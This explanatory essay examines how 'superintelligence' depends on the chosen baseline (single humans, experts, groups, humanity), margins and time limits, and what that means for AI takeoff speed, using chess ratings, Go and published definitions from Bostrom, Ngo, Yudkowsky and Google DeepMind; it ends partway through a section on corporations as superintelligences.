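# Defining superintelligence relative to humans and other species, and why the baseline matters for AI takeoff

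## What is compared when an AI is called superintelligent

Superintelligence is the usual term for a possible future AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers make this comparison with humans in different ways. Some claim that an AI will be smarter than a person. Others claim that it will be smarter than humanity, meaning that it will solve problems that everyone alive, working together with all their libraries and laboratories, could not. Still others claim that it will be as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees.

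These are separate claims. An AI could be smarter than any single person and still be outperformed by a good university department. It could also narrowly outperform all of humanity working together, yet have a far smaller lead over humans than humans have over chimpanzees. The chimpanzee comparison describes the size of a gap but doesn't specify what is being compared, which could be one human and one chimpanzee, or modern industry and all the chimpanzees in the forest.

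### A comparison with five blanks

Every claim of this sort fits one form:

> System X exceeds baseline Y, on tasks D, under conditions K, by margin M.

X is the AI, including how many copies of it are running and on what hardware. Y is the person, group or species it is compared with, and D is the range of tasks. K covers the time allowed, the number of people, their tools and the date. K is as much a part of the baseline as Y, because a chemist with ten years and a laboratory can do far more than a chemist with an afternoon. M is how far X must outperform Y to count as superintelligent. Nobody can check a claim that omits any of these, and two people who fill in the missing part differently may argue even though their views are compatible.

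The form is easiest to try on chess, because each game has a score and there is a long record of games. Let X be a leading chess engine (a program that chooses moves) and D be chess only.

A chess engine beats a single grandmaster. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, and ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* likewise treats the comparison between the best human and an engine as irrelevant after that year. Before then, which side was stronger depended on how much time the players had. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, 5–3 over eight games. Rebel won the blitz games, played at five minutes a side plus a few seconds a move, 3–1. Anand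 won the games at tournament pace, with two hours on the clock, 1½–½, though two games are thin evidence that he was stronger at that speed.

The margin, M, is harder to measure. Once a program wins nearly every game, the match score stops rising however much stronger the program becomes. Players get around this with handicaps. In 2020 the engine Komodo played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon with one of its knights missing from the start, and Smerdon won 5–1. Under the rules of that match, the engine's margin over that grandmaster was worth less than a knight. This measurement is crude, but nobody has a comparable one for most of the tasks that matter.

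There is much less evidence about how chess engines compare with teams. In two matches in Bilbao, in 2004 and 2005, three programs beat three strong human players 8½–3½ and 8–4, but each human played alone, so these matches compared programs with individuals. The nearest evidence about many people working on one position comes from a game between humans. In 2025 the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen drew with about 143,000 opponents who worked together over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*, 2025). If a crowd of that size plays about as well as Carlsen, an engine much stronger than Carlsen is also stronger than the crowd, but one drawn game is weak evidence that the crowd is that good. Chess may also suit crowds badly, because each turn ends in a single move and there is little work to divide, so I would not infer that 143,000 engineers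 can do no more than one.

Whether a chess engine outplays a grandmaster who also has an engine depends on the date. Kasparov introduced this kind of play in 1998. Between 2005 and 2008, online "freestyle" tournaments let players consult any program they liked, and *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone. An analysis from the University at Buffalo, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, supports a weaker claim, since whether the human added anything depended on how moves were scored. It compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by programs playing alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge. Of the hundred performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 were freestyle. When performances were ranked by the size of their errors, freestyle teams took slightly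 less than half of the top places.

Engines have since become much stronger. The computer scientists Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse here. Write P for performance, H for the human and A for the AI:

- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

If a human scores 50 alone, an engine scores 90 alone and the two score 80 together, the pair does 30 points better than the human but 10 points worse than the engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments which found that, on average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (augmentation) but not better than the stronger of the two alone (synergy). They also argue that once an engine is far ahead, a human partner has fewer and fewer chances to improve its choice but can still make it worse.

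The damage is limited, though, because a grandmaster who holds the same engine, on the same hardware, can play its moves. The engine's margin over the pair therefore cannot exceed the harm the grandmaster does by overruling it. Correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and take days over a move, suggests how close such contests become. In the world championship final that ended in 2022, 119 of 136 games were draws, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on chess.com, and one player lost 13 of the remaining 17. Jon Edwards took the title on tie-breaks with two wins and fourteen draws. Half a century earlier, without engines, Hans Berliner won the same title with twelve more wins than losses, as Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

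The same chess engine can be far ahead of a grandmaster playing alone and barely ahead, if at all, of that grandmaster playing with a copy of the engine.

### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Intelligence here means success at solving problems and reaching goals. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly uses the word for the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever goes on inside the system. Defining intelligence by what a system can do is useful because an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have the same effects whether or not philosophers agreed that it was thinking.

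A limitation of this definition is that success at a task does not show how a system achieved it, so how well the system will do at other tasks remains uncertain. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that 63 dealt with choosing a move, while only 17 dealt with planning over a longer horizon. They cite a neural network that learned from positions annotated by an engine and reached grandmaster level without explicitly searching through future moves. Strong moves are therefore poor evidence that a system plans ahead, and widening D from chess to science or politics requires evidence from those fields.

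Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which human they use, with some choosing a typical adult and others a skilled professional. A superintelligence far exceeds a stated human baseline on nearly all cognitive tasks, and that baseline can range from one person to all of humanity. A chess engine is not a superintelligence under any of these definitions, because it is superhuman only at chess.

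### Takeoff: speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated lower level, usually human level, to a stated higher one, usually superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured its speed by the calendar time between the two levels, as the forum essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains. He counted minutes, hours or days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes gradual improvement over months or years as slow, so a two-year takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate is slow by CeSIA's definition.

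Continuity is a separate property. A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted; CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise. People often confuse the two properties, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, another forum essay, points out. To illustrate the difference, suppose researchers had a scale on which the human baseline scores 100 and superintelligence begins at 800.

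| Kind of takeoff | Two years before human level | One year before | Human level | One year after | Two years after | Time from 100 to 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, continuous | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 3 years |
| Slow, continuous | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 70 years |
| Slow, discontinuous | 80 | 90 | 100 | 300 | 310 | 51 years |
| Fast, discontinuous | 80 | 90 | 100 | 800 | 810 | 1 year |

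If human level is a score of 100 and superintelligence is 800, an AI whose score doubles every year goes from one to the other in three years. This growth is predictable, since anyone who had plotted earlier scores of 25, 50 and 100 would have predicted 200 next. If the score had instead been rising by ten points a year and then jumped from 100 to 300 in one year, that jump would equal twenty years of progress at the old rate. But if the old rate then returned, superintelligence would still be fifty years away.

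*More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* draws a finer distinction between how steep the curve is and how much clock time it takes up. Clock time largely determines whether people can react to a warning, though the essay adds that almost-general AIs might speed up their work if progress is smooth. A jump at or just before AGI matters more for whether one company or government could get too far ahead for anyone to stop. The essay also notes that slow, smooth progress has its own danger, since people may get used to each change and never become alarmed.

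The last column of the table depends on where the two marks are set. If the mark for superintelligence is moved from 800 down to 400, the slow, continuous takeoff lasts 30 years instead of 70, along the same curve. The leap from 100 to 300 is as large as before. Changing the baseline can therefore change the length of a takeoff without changing the underlying progress, and crossing a mark does not show that a system's progress jumped.

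### Which human, and when

Even "human level" is ambiguous. In the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one commenter objects that people conflate, without noticing, the intelligence of a modern educated human, of humanity as a whole, and of "a randomly selected Homo sapiens from history". The commenter points out that our species existed for well over 100,000 years before it began farming. Nobody today would call an AI "human-level" if it needed 100,000 years to work out how plants grow. Another participant replies that this underrates hunter-gatherers, who already relied on elaborate, inherited ways of preparing food.

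These remarks come from a discussion thread and don't show how common the mistake is, but the distinction holds up. An educated adult has learned in a few years of school what took many generations to discover. Another commenter in the thread observes that most people can learn maths but few would have invented Arabic numerals. Comparing an AI with "a human" usually means comparing it with a person plus a large body of inherited knowledge, the size of which depends on when that person lives.

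The baseline can also move after the AI arrives. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* distinguishes how fast AI improves by the clock from how fast it improves compared with humans, who can use AIs, learn from them and share what they learn. If people improve in this way, the gap between AI and humans can grow more slowly than AI ability does. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2025 chess experiment in which researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that combines learned judgement with search, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, whose performance then improved. Four players are too few to show how much humans can learn this way, and chess engines remain well ahead, but the training slightly raised the standard that "better than the best grandmaster" refers to.

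People use comparisons like these to argue about whether to expect a jump in AI progress, how long takeoff will last, and how capable an AI must be before it is dangerous. An author may reach a conclusion with one baseline in mind while a reader accepts it with another. Which of these conclusions still hold if the baseline changes?

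## A single human as the baseline

The earliest definitions compare a machine with one person. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Both definitions require a wide margin over the best human, so a machine that only narrowly beat the leading person in each field would meet neither.

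Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence more generally, as any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all" the areas that matter. This definition no longer refers to the best brains, so "humans" could mean typical people, leading experts or everyone working together. Good's "all" is also stricter than "practically every" or "virtually all". A machine that far outdid everyone at everything except comedy would not meet Good's definition, but it could meet Bostrom's.

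### Typical people and experts

Definitions of AGI usually use a less exceptional person as the baseline. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as an AI that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. A chess engine fails because it lacks versatility, and so would a brilliant coding assistant that could not remember the previous day's work. An AI can pass without being the best in the world at anything, since very few well-educated adults are.

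Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median human on most cognitive tasks as their baseline in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect the first AI to reach this level to be superhuman at many things already, because current models are. They equate the level with "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, though that level has a slightly different baseline, since it compares AI with skilled adults. According to a summary by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, an "Emerging" system matches unskilled humans, a Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all skilled adults.

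The word "skilled" makes a large difference. The median adult knows no Hungarian, so an AI that knew none would match the median adult at translating it. To match the median skilled adult, the AI would have to translate about as well as someone who knows both languages. Most people have also never learned to do much of the work that professionals do, so an AI could match the median adult at those tasks with very little ability.

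Expert baselines have the opposite problem. Nobody is an expert at everything, so "better than the best human" usually means a different human for each task. An AI that only ties with the best cardiologist, tax lawyer and bridge engineer, each in their own field, can do more than any one of them. Keep the Future Human, a website about AI policy, sets its threshold for AGI at a level that it says no human reaches, and that only a large number of top experts combined would have. Genewein and colleagues likewise remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it at none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall short of what they call ASI (artificial superintelligence), which has to beat large groups of experts.

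Some writers judge an AI by its overall performance rather than task by task. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. Such an AI may be only mildly smarter, and top humans may still beat it at a few tasks. They reserve "superintelligent" for an AI that no individual or real group of people could compete with in any domain of practical importance. They mostly avoid "AGI" and "human-level" because each could reasonably mean several things.

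The table applies these definitions to three imaginary systems.

| Definition | Matches the median adult at everything | Matches the top expert in every field | Narrowly beats the top expert in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good; Bostrom (1998) | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging | Virtuoso | Superhuman |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably below AGI | AGI | AGI |
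| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | Between AGI and ASI | Between AGI and ASI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not superhuman | Not superhuman | Superhuman |

The last column matters most for arguments about superintelligence. The same machine has reached the top level of one scheme but not superintelligence in three others.

### Margins measured in human gaps

Words such as "far" and "greatly" don't specify how much better than humans a superintelligence must be. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the margin using differences between people. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks by a gap "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". It applies the same rule to research alone, comparing a "superintelligent AI researcher" with the top and the median researcher at an AI company. A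 separate milestone, for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything, requires no margin.

Write B for the best human's score, T for the typical professional's and S for the score at which superintelligence begins. Taking "2x greater" to mean twice as large:

- S = B + 2(B − T) = 3B − 2T

This rule is appealing because most people have some idea how much better a leading surgeon or lawyer is than an ordinary one. It also makes the threshold very sensitive to who counts as typical, since lowering T by one point raises S by two.

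Chess makes this easy to calculate, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

- expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. If a typical professional is rated 2500, the rating a player needs for the grandmaster title, the gap is 382 points, and superintelligence at chess begins at 3646, twice that gap above Carlsen's peak. At his peak, Carlsen would expect to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games against a player of that strength.

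Other choices of typical player are just as reasonable. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts professional level at 2200, which moves the threshold to 4246. Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* gives the range 2000 to 2199 for an "Expert". With a typical player at 2000, the threshold is 4646, and Carlsen would expect about one point in 25,700 games against a player at that threshold.

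It may be impossible to play well enough to meet this threshold. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would have a rating of about 3600. If that is right, choosing a typical player rated below about 2523 puts the threshold beyond perfect play, and no machine could be superintelligent at chess. The maximum possible rating is uncertain, though, and AI Impacts knows of no upper bound.

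Who counts as the best human matters even more, because each point added to B raises the threshold by three. In July 2020 the strongest engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 3558. With a typical player at 2500, that rating passes the threshold of 3553 set by Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851, but not the threshold of 3646 set by Carlsen's peak. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record is already partly due to what top players have learned from chess programs.

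Comparing human and engine ratings is risky. Elo ratings measure differences between players who have met, directly or through common opponents. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted result of any game between two engines. Only games between humans and engines connect the two scales, and top players have seldom played engines on equal terms since the mid-2000s. The 676-point gap between Carlsen and the best engine of 2020 therefore depends on a long chain of games between engines.

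Many tasks have a much firmer limit on performance than chess does. If the median professional scores 60 on an exam marked out of 100 and the best scores 90, a superintelligence would need to score 150. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, so no player can do better than match a program that follows the solution. The definition can be met only if "virtually all" leaves room for every exception of this kind. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a similar definition of AGI is useless until someone says what "virtually" means. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. The definition still has some use, since it plainly excludes a system that is superhuman only at programming, but two forecasters could agree about every ability of an AI and still disagree on whether it qualified.

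The rule works better for open-ended work such as research, but the result still depends on how the gap is measured. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Suppose an ordinary researcher produces 1 unit of work and the best produces 10. If the gap is measured as a difference, it is 9 units, and a superintelligence two gaps above the best researcher must produce 28. If it is measured as a ratio, it is tenfold, and a superintelligence must produce 1,000. Elo works like a ratio, because a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same amount.

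### How wide the human range is

Any margin measured in gaps between humans depends on how much humans differ, and writers on AI disagree widely about that. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) draws intelligence as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, whereas the scale that seems natural in everyday life runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. He placed the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts and differ, at most, by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain design differs much more. When Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

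The blogger Scott Alexander put invented numbers on both pictures in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). On the first scale, rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. The second scale, which he thought closer to the biology, has rats at 30 and chimpanzees at 60 but puts the humans close together, with the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. An AI that gained two points a year would take 70 years to go from the village idiot to Einstein on the first scale and five years on the second.

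Alexander's evidence for the narrow range included the board game Go. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range, from programs that were already better than beginners by 1987 to AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player in 2017. The two accounts are compatible because Alexander's six months cover only the step from professionals to champions, while Grace's period also covers weaker players.

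Earlier work by Grace had changed Alexander's mind. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he wrote that he had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing, but that computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to genius level in field after field. AI Impacts (2020) later published a series of such timings.

| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between them |
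|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the best human (2017) | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

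The time AI spends outside the human range is just as informative. Chess programs took almost no time to reach beginner level once they could play at all, and by 2020 they had kept improving for at least 14 years after surpassing the best human. Image classifiers, by contrast, took over 14 years to match an untrained human and only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Progress on ImageNet resembles Yudkowsky's line, with a long approach to human level and a short crossing of the human range, while progress in chess resembles Hofstadter's.

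Chess programs did not start improving faster after they passed the best human either. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post, follows the Swedish list back to 1984, when the top program was rated 1631. AI Impacts reports that the top rating had reached 2902 by 2006, a gain of about 58 points a year. Over the next 14 years, the gain was about 47 points a year. Better hardware accounts for part of the gain in both periods.

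Mathematics provides a more recent case. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They were one point short of a gold medal and took up to three days over a single problem. In July 2025 a version of the company's Gemini model scored 35, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours a session. AI had crossed that part of the human range in a year, although some pupils scored higher. Contest problems soon became a less interesting test. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the work that AI had produced by 2026, many of them in a form that lets a computer check the proof.

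Crossing times also depend on how fast researchers add computing power. Vinding points out that computing power grew a million-fold in the four decades between a program that could beat a novice and one that could beat Kasparov. Genewein and colleagues write that the computing used in the largest AI training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes about ten years. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for playing chess and the second is for training AI, but it is still a reason not to apply the 49 years of chess directly to current AI.

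These tasks are also not a fair sample. Four of the five are games, and AI Impacts acknowledges the same bias in its earlier list. It had not studied arithmetic, where machines passed everyone long ago. One Slate Star Codex reader suggested that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, so nobody stages a match at compiling spreadsheets. Tasks with long crossings produce many years of interesting matches, which makes them more likely to appear in a table like this one.

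How long AI took to cross the human range also depends on where the count begins. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and was superhuman within hours. The forum essay *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* does not count this as a quick crossing, because the first programs at the level of a weak human had appeared decades earlier. Counting from those programs is the right way to measure the whole field's progress, which is what a forecast of AI needs. The same essay puts the gap between Carlsen and the median human at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median and a "dumb human", but chess ratings give this little support. AI Impacts rates beginners at 800 and average players at 1500, so the gap from average to best is about twice the gap from beginner to average. The median human plays less chess than the average rated player, which would raise the ratio, but hardly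 to 1,000.

Vinding uses the same ratings to reverse the proportions of Yudkowsky's line, which puts nearly all of the distance beyond Einstein. An early beginner, at about 300, is some 2,600 points below the best human, who is only about 700 points below Vinding's estimated ceiling. However, chess tests the lower part of the line better than the upper part, because many positions are draws if neither side makes a mistake. Extra understanding therefore eventually stops winning extra games, and the ratings of the strongest players bunch together. Science and engineering have no known limit of that sort, and Vinding grants that chess does not represent the full picture.

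Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Yudkowsky compares the design of brains, Vinding compares results, and AI Impacts is most interested in the effort it takes to build a machine of a given ability. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts argues that design is a poor guide to results. Runners have almost identical bodies but very different speeds, and a brain-dead patient's brain may have much the same architecture as a healthy one. Results are also a poor guide to effort. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine would be to improve.

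Alexander thought that mutations left too much unexplained and considered whether chess makes poor use of the brain. He imagined a child whose expensive computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of blocks inside the game. Weak chess players may likewise have a powerful brain that they can apply to chess only indirectly, while strong players have learned to use more of it. If so, the wide range in chess skill reflects training and access to the brain's power more than underlying capacity, and human capacity could still be as uniform as Yudkowsky believes. Alexander doubted that this fully explained the range, because driving skill also varies widely, and driving ought to suit the brain much better than chess does.

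All of these scales also assume that minds can be ranked along a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, rejects this "linear model" because a system can be outstanding at one kind of task and fail at another that looks easy. This problem doesn't arise for a single task, such as chess or labelling photographs, and the evidence suggests that human ability varies widely in games but little in image recognition. No comparable measurement exists for general intelligence.

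When the margin for superintelligence is measured in gaps between humans, uncertainty about the width of the human range affects the threshold twice. A wider range puts the best human further above the typical one, and superintelligence further above the best. If the average human is typical and Einstein is the best, superintelligence begins at 400 on Alexander's wide scale, and an AI that starts at average and gains two points a year takes 150 years to reach it. On his narrow scale, superintelligence begins at 104, and an AI starting at average and improving at the same rate takes three years.

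## Groups of humans, and humans with tools, as the baseline

People rarely do difficult intellectual work alone. Teams of engineers design airliners, and even a scientist working alone relies on libraries, instruments and other people's results. Some definitions of superintelligence therefore compare an AI with a group, sometimes all of humanity.

### Bostrom's two lines

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom draws machine intelligence as a curve that rises past two horizontal lines. The lower line represents one representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries, and the upper line represents the combined intellectual ability of humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, describes an AI that passes human level, then reaches a "crossover" after which it does most of the work of improving itself.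 Later it matches the whole of civilisation. Finally it becomes a "strong superintelligence", a civilisation-level superintelligence that Bostrom describes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".

Bostrom's general definition refers only to "humans", which could mean individuals or groups. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained about this ambiguity in a forum discussion of takeoff speeds, where he had to guess that it meant individuals. He also couldn't tell whether the threshold stays fixed, for instance at what people could do in 2014, or moves as people improve. If it moves, an AI could keep getting better without ever becoming superintelligent, as long as people kept pace. Bensinger thought neither a fixed nor a moving threshold was strategically important.

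Bostrom anchors both lines for his curve to about 2014, so later gains in human ability don't raise them. His general definition has no date, though, and at least one reader thought he cared about a moving threshold. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, this reader considers an AI built in 2100 that is superintelligent compared with the people of 2014 but stupid compared with the people of 2100. The reader expects that Bostrom would have little interest in it unless it might lead to an AI that far outdid its own contemporaries.

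Bostrom adds another baseline when he discusses groups. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Current cognitive systems include companies and scientific fields, so a group must far outperform existing groups to qualify, whereas a single AI might only need to far outperform a person. A reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion found this strange, arguing that if something special happens once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should initially expect something similar when an organisation reaches the same level. Setting a higher threshold for organisations makes that possibility easy to overlook.

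### Ngo's clock

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines the baseline by how much time the humans have. In his *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), a system counts as a "t-AGI" if it outperforms the majority of human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo sets aside how long the AI runs and how many copies of it work on the problem, although he suggests that a principled definition would account for the fraction of the world's computing power it needs. He uses experts rather than typical people because most people have never learned most tasks.

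| Time for the human expert | Examples of what the AI must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, write short articles |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make new scientific discoveries |
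| 1 year | Basically everything |

The table stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always break a longer project, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. One reader objected that it takes many years to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch, and that an AI able to do every existing job but unable to learn a new one would still leave work for humans.

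Another reader pointed out that timing only an expert's answer leaves out the years of preparation behind it. The physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he had spent years building intuitions. The reader suggested allowing the human only knowledge that appears repeatedly on the internet. Ngo preferred to count the preparation as part of the task. If the task is to spend a month researching a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), only a 1-month AGI has to be able to do it. He thought it unfair to ask an AI the exact questions that one expert had just spent that month studying. This seems right to me for testing whether an AI can do research, but an employer choosing between the expert and the AI will care about what each already knows.

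The same reader doubted that all one-month tasks are equally hard for an AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and the reader expected AI to manage it soon, whereas a month of original engineering might require a different kind of system. Ngo agreed that AI won't master all tasks of the same length at once. He predicted only that it would master them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

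To describe superhuman ability, Ngo adds a second number, n, for the size of a group. Write P for performance on a task:

- t-AGI: P(AI) > P(one expert with time t), for most experts and most cognitive tasks
- (t,n)-AGI: P(AI) > P(n people working together for time t), for any group of n people

The second definition is stricter even when n is 1, because a 1-day AGI has to beat most experts, while a (1 day, 1)-AGI has to beat every human. Adding people to the group can only raise the standard, provided that they are free to sit idle, and giving the group more time raises it too. But the definition doesn't give a complete ranking of AIs. One person working for ten years and ten people working for one year both supply ten person-years, but the individual may do better at a problem that needs one continuous line of thought, and the ten may do better at building software. An AI could therefore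 beat either and lose to the other.

Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms everyone alive working together for a year. This definition uses the same comparison group as Bostrom's upper threshold but requires no margin, so an AI that narrowly beat humanity would meet it without being a strong superintelligence. The conditions of the comparison also need to be specified. If all eight billion people worked on one problem, nobody would be left to grow food, but if most of them kept doing their jobs, the group working on the problem would be much smaller than eight billion. The time limit also matters because humanity achieves far more in thirty years than in one.

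### Google DeepMind's threshold

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. The AI must also work faster than the group, "say by a factor of 10 or more". They compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

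The amount of human work is easy to calculate:

- 10,000 experts × 10 years = 100,000 expert-years
- 50,000 experts × 10 years = 500,000 expert-years
- 90,000 experts × 10 years = 900,000 expert-years

A superintelligence has to produce a better result than this in about a year. In Ngo's version, everyone alive works for one year, which comes to eight billion person-years, or 16,000 times the middle figure of 500,000. That doesn't make Ngo's threshold 16,000 times harder to meet, because few of those people would be experts in the problem and they would have only a tenth as long. An AI could in principle beat everyone alive over one year and still lose to 50,000 specialists who had ten.

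Genewein and colleagues define the group baseline as the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the most suitable size. Real organisations fall short of this ideal because they duplicate work, lose good ideas and promote the wrong people, so an AI that outperformed every existing company might still not meet it.

A superintelligence may also be a group, made up of millions of AI copies working in parallel. If an AI only matches a human expert in each field and works at human speed, 100,000 copies supply 100,000 expert-years of work in a year. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes superintelligence, as a bare minimum, as many AIs that each surpass the top human expert and run at 100 times human speed. At that speed, 1,000 copies of the expert-level AI would supply the same 100,000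 expert-years. Producing this much work therefore doesn't require an AI that thinks better than an expert.

Finishing in a tenth of the time is harder to achieve with copies. Suppose eight years of a ten-year project consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Extra workers can shorten only the other two years, so the AI has to complete the dependent steps much faster, which is sometimes impossible. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion observed that even a superintelligent drug developer would, at least at first, have to give people the drug and wait years to see its effects. If "virtually all tasks" includes work like this, a requirement to finish ten times sooner could rule out a system that beat the experts at all intellectual work.

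The date limits the technology the group starts with. With enough time and good enough technology, the group could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, and then no AI could outperform the group. Genewein and colleagues judge that tens of thousands of people starting from 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. What happened after 2010 is a rough check on that judgment. Researchers' successes with large neural networks began only in 2012, and by 2020 the field had produced AlphaGo and GPT-3 but nothing close to a superintelligence. This evidence is only suggestive, because a perfectly coordinated group aiming only at superintelligence might have gone further.

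The figures are meant to be illustrative, and the same report is looser elsewhere. Its summary describes a superintelligence as a system that outperforms "thousands" of experts working for "years". If that means 5,000 experts working for three years, the total is 15,000 expert-years, less than a sixth of the lowest figure above.

### Are companies already superintelligent?

A group can also be considered a superintelligence itself, rather than the baseline for one. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples because they have capabilities that individual humans lack. The abstract of his talk, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be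 the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, adds markets to the list.

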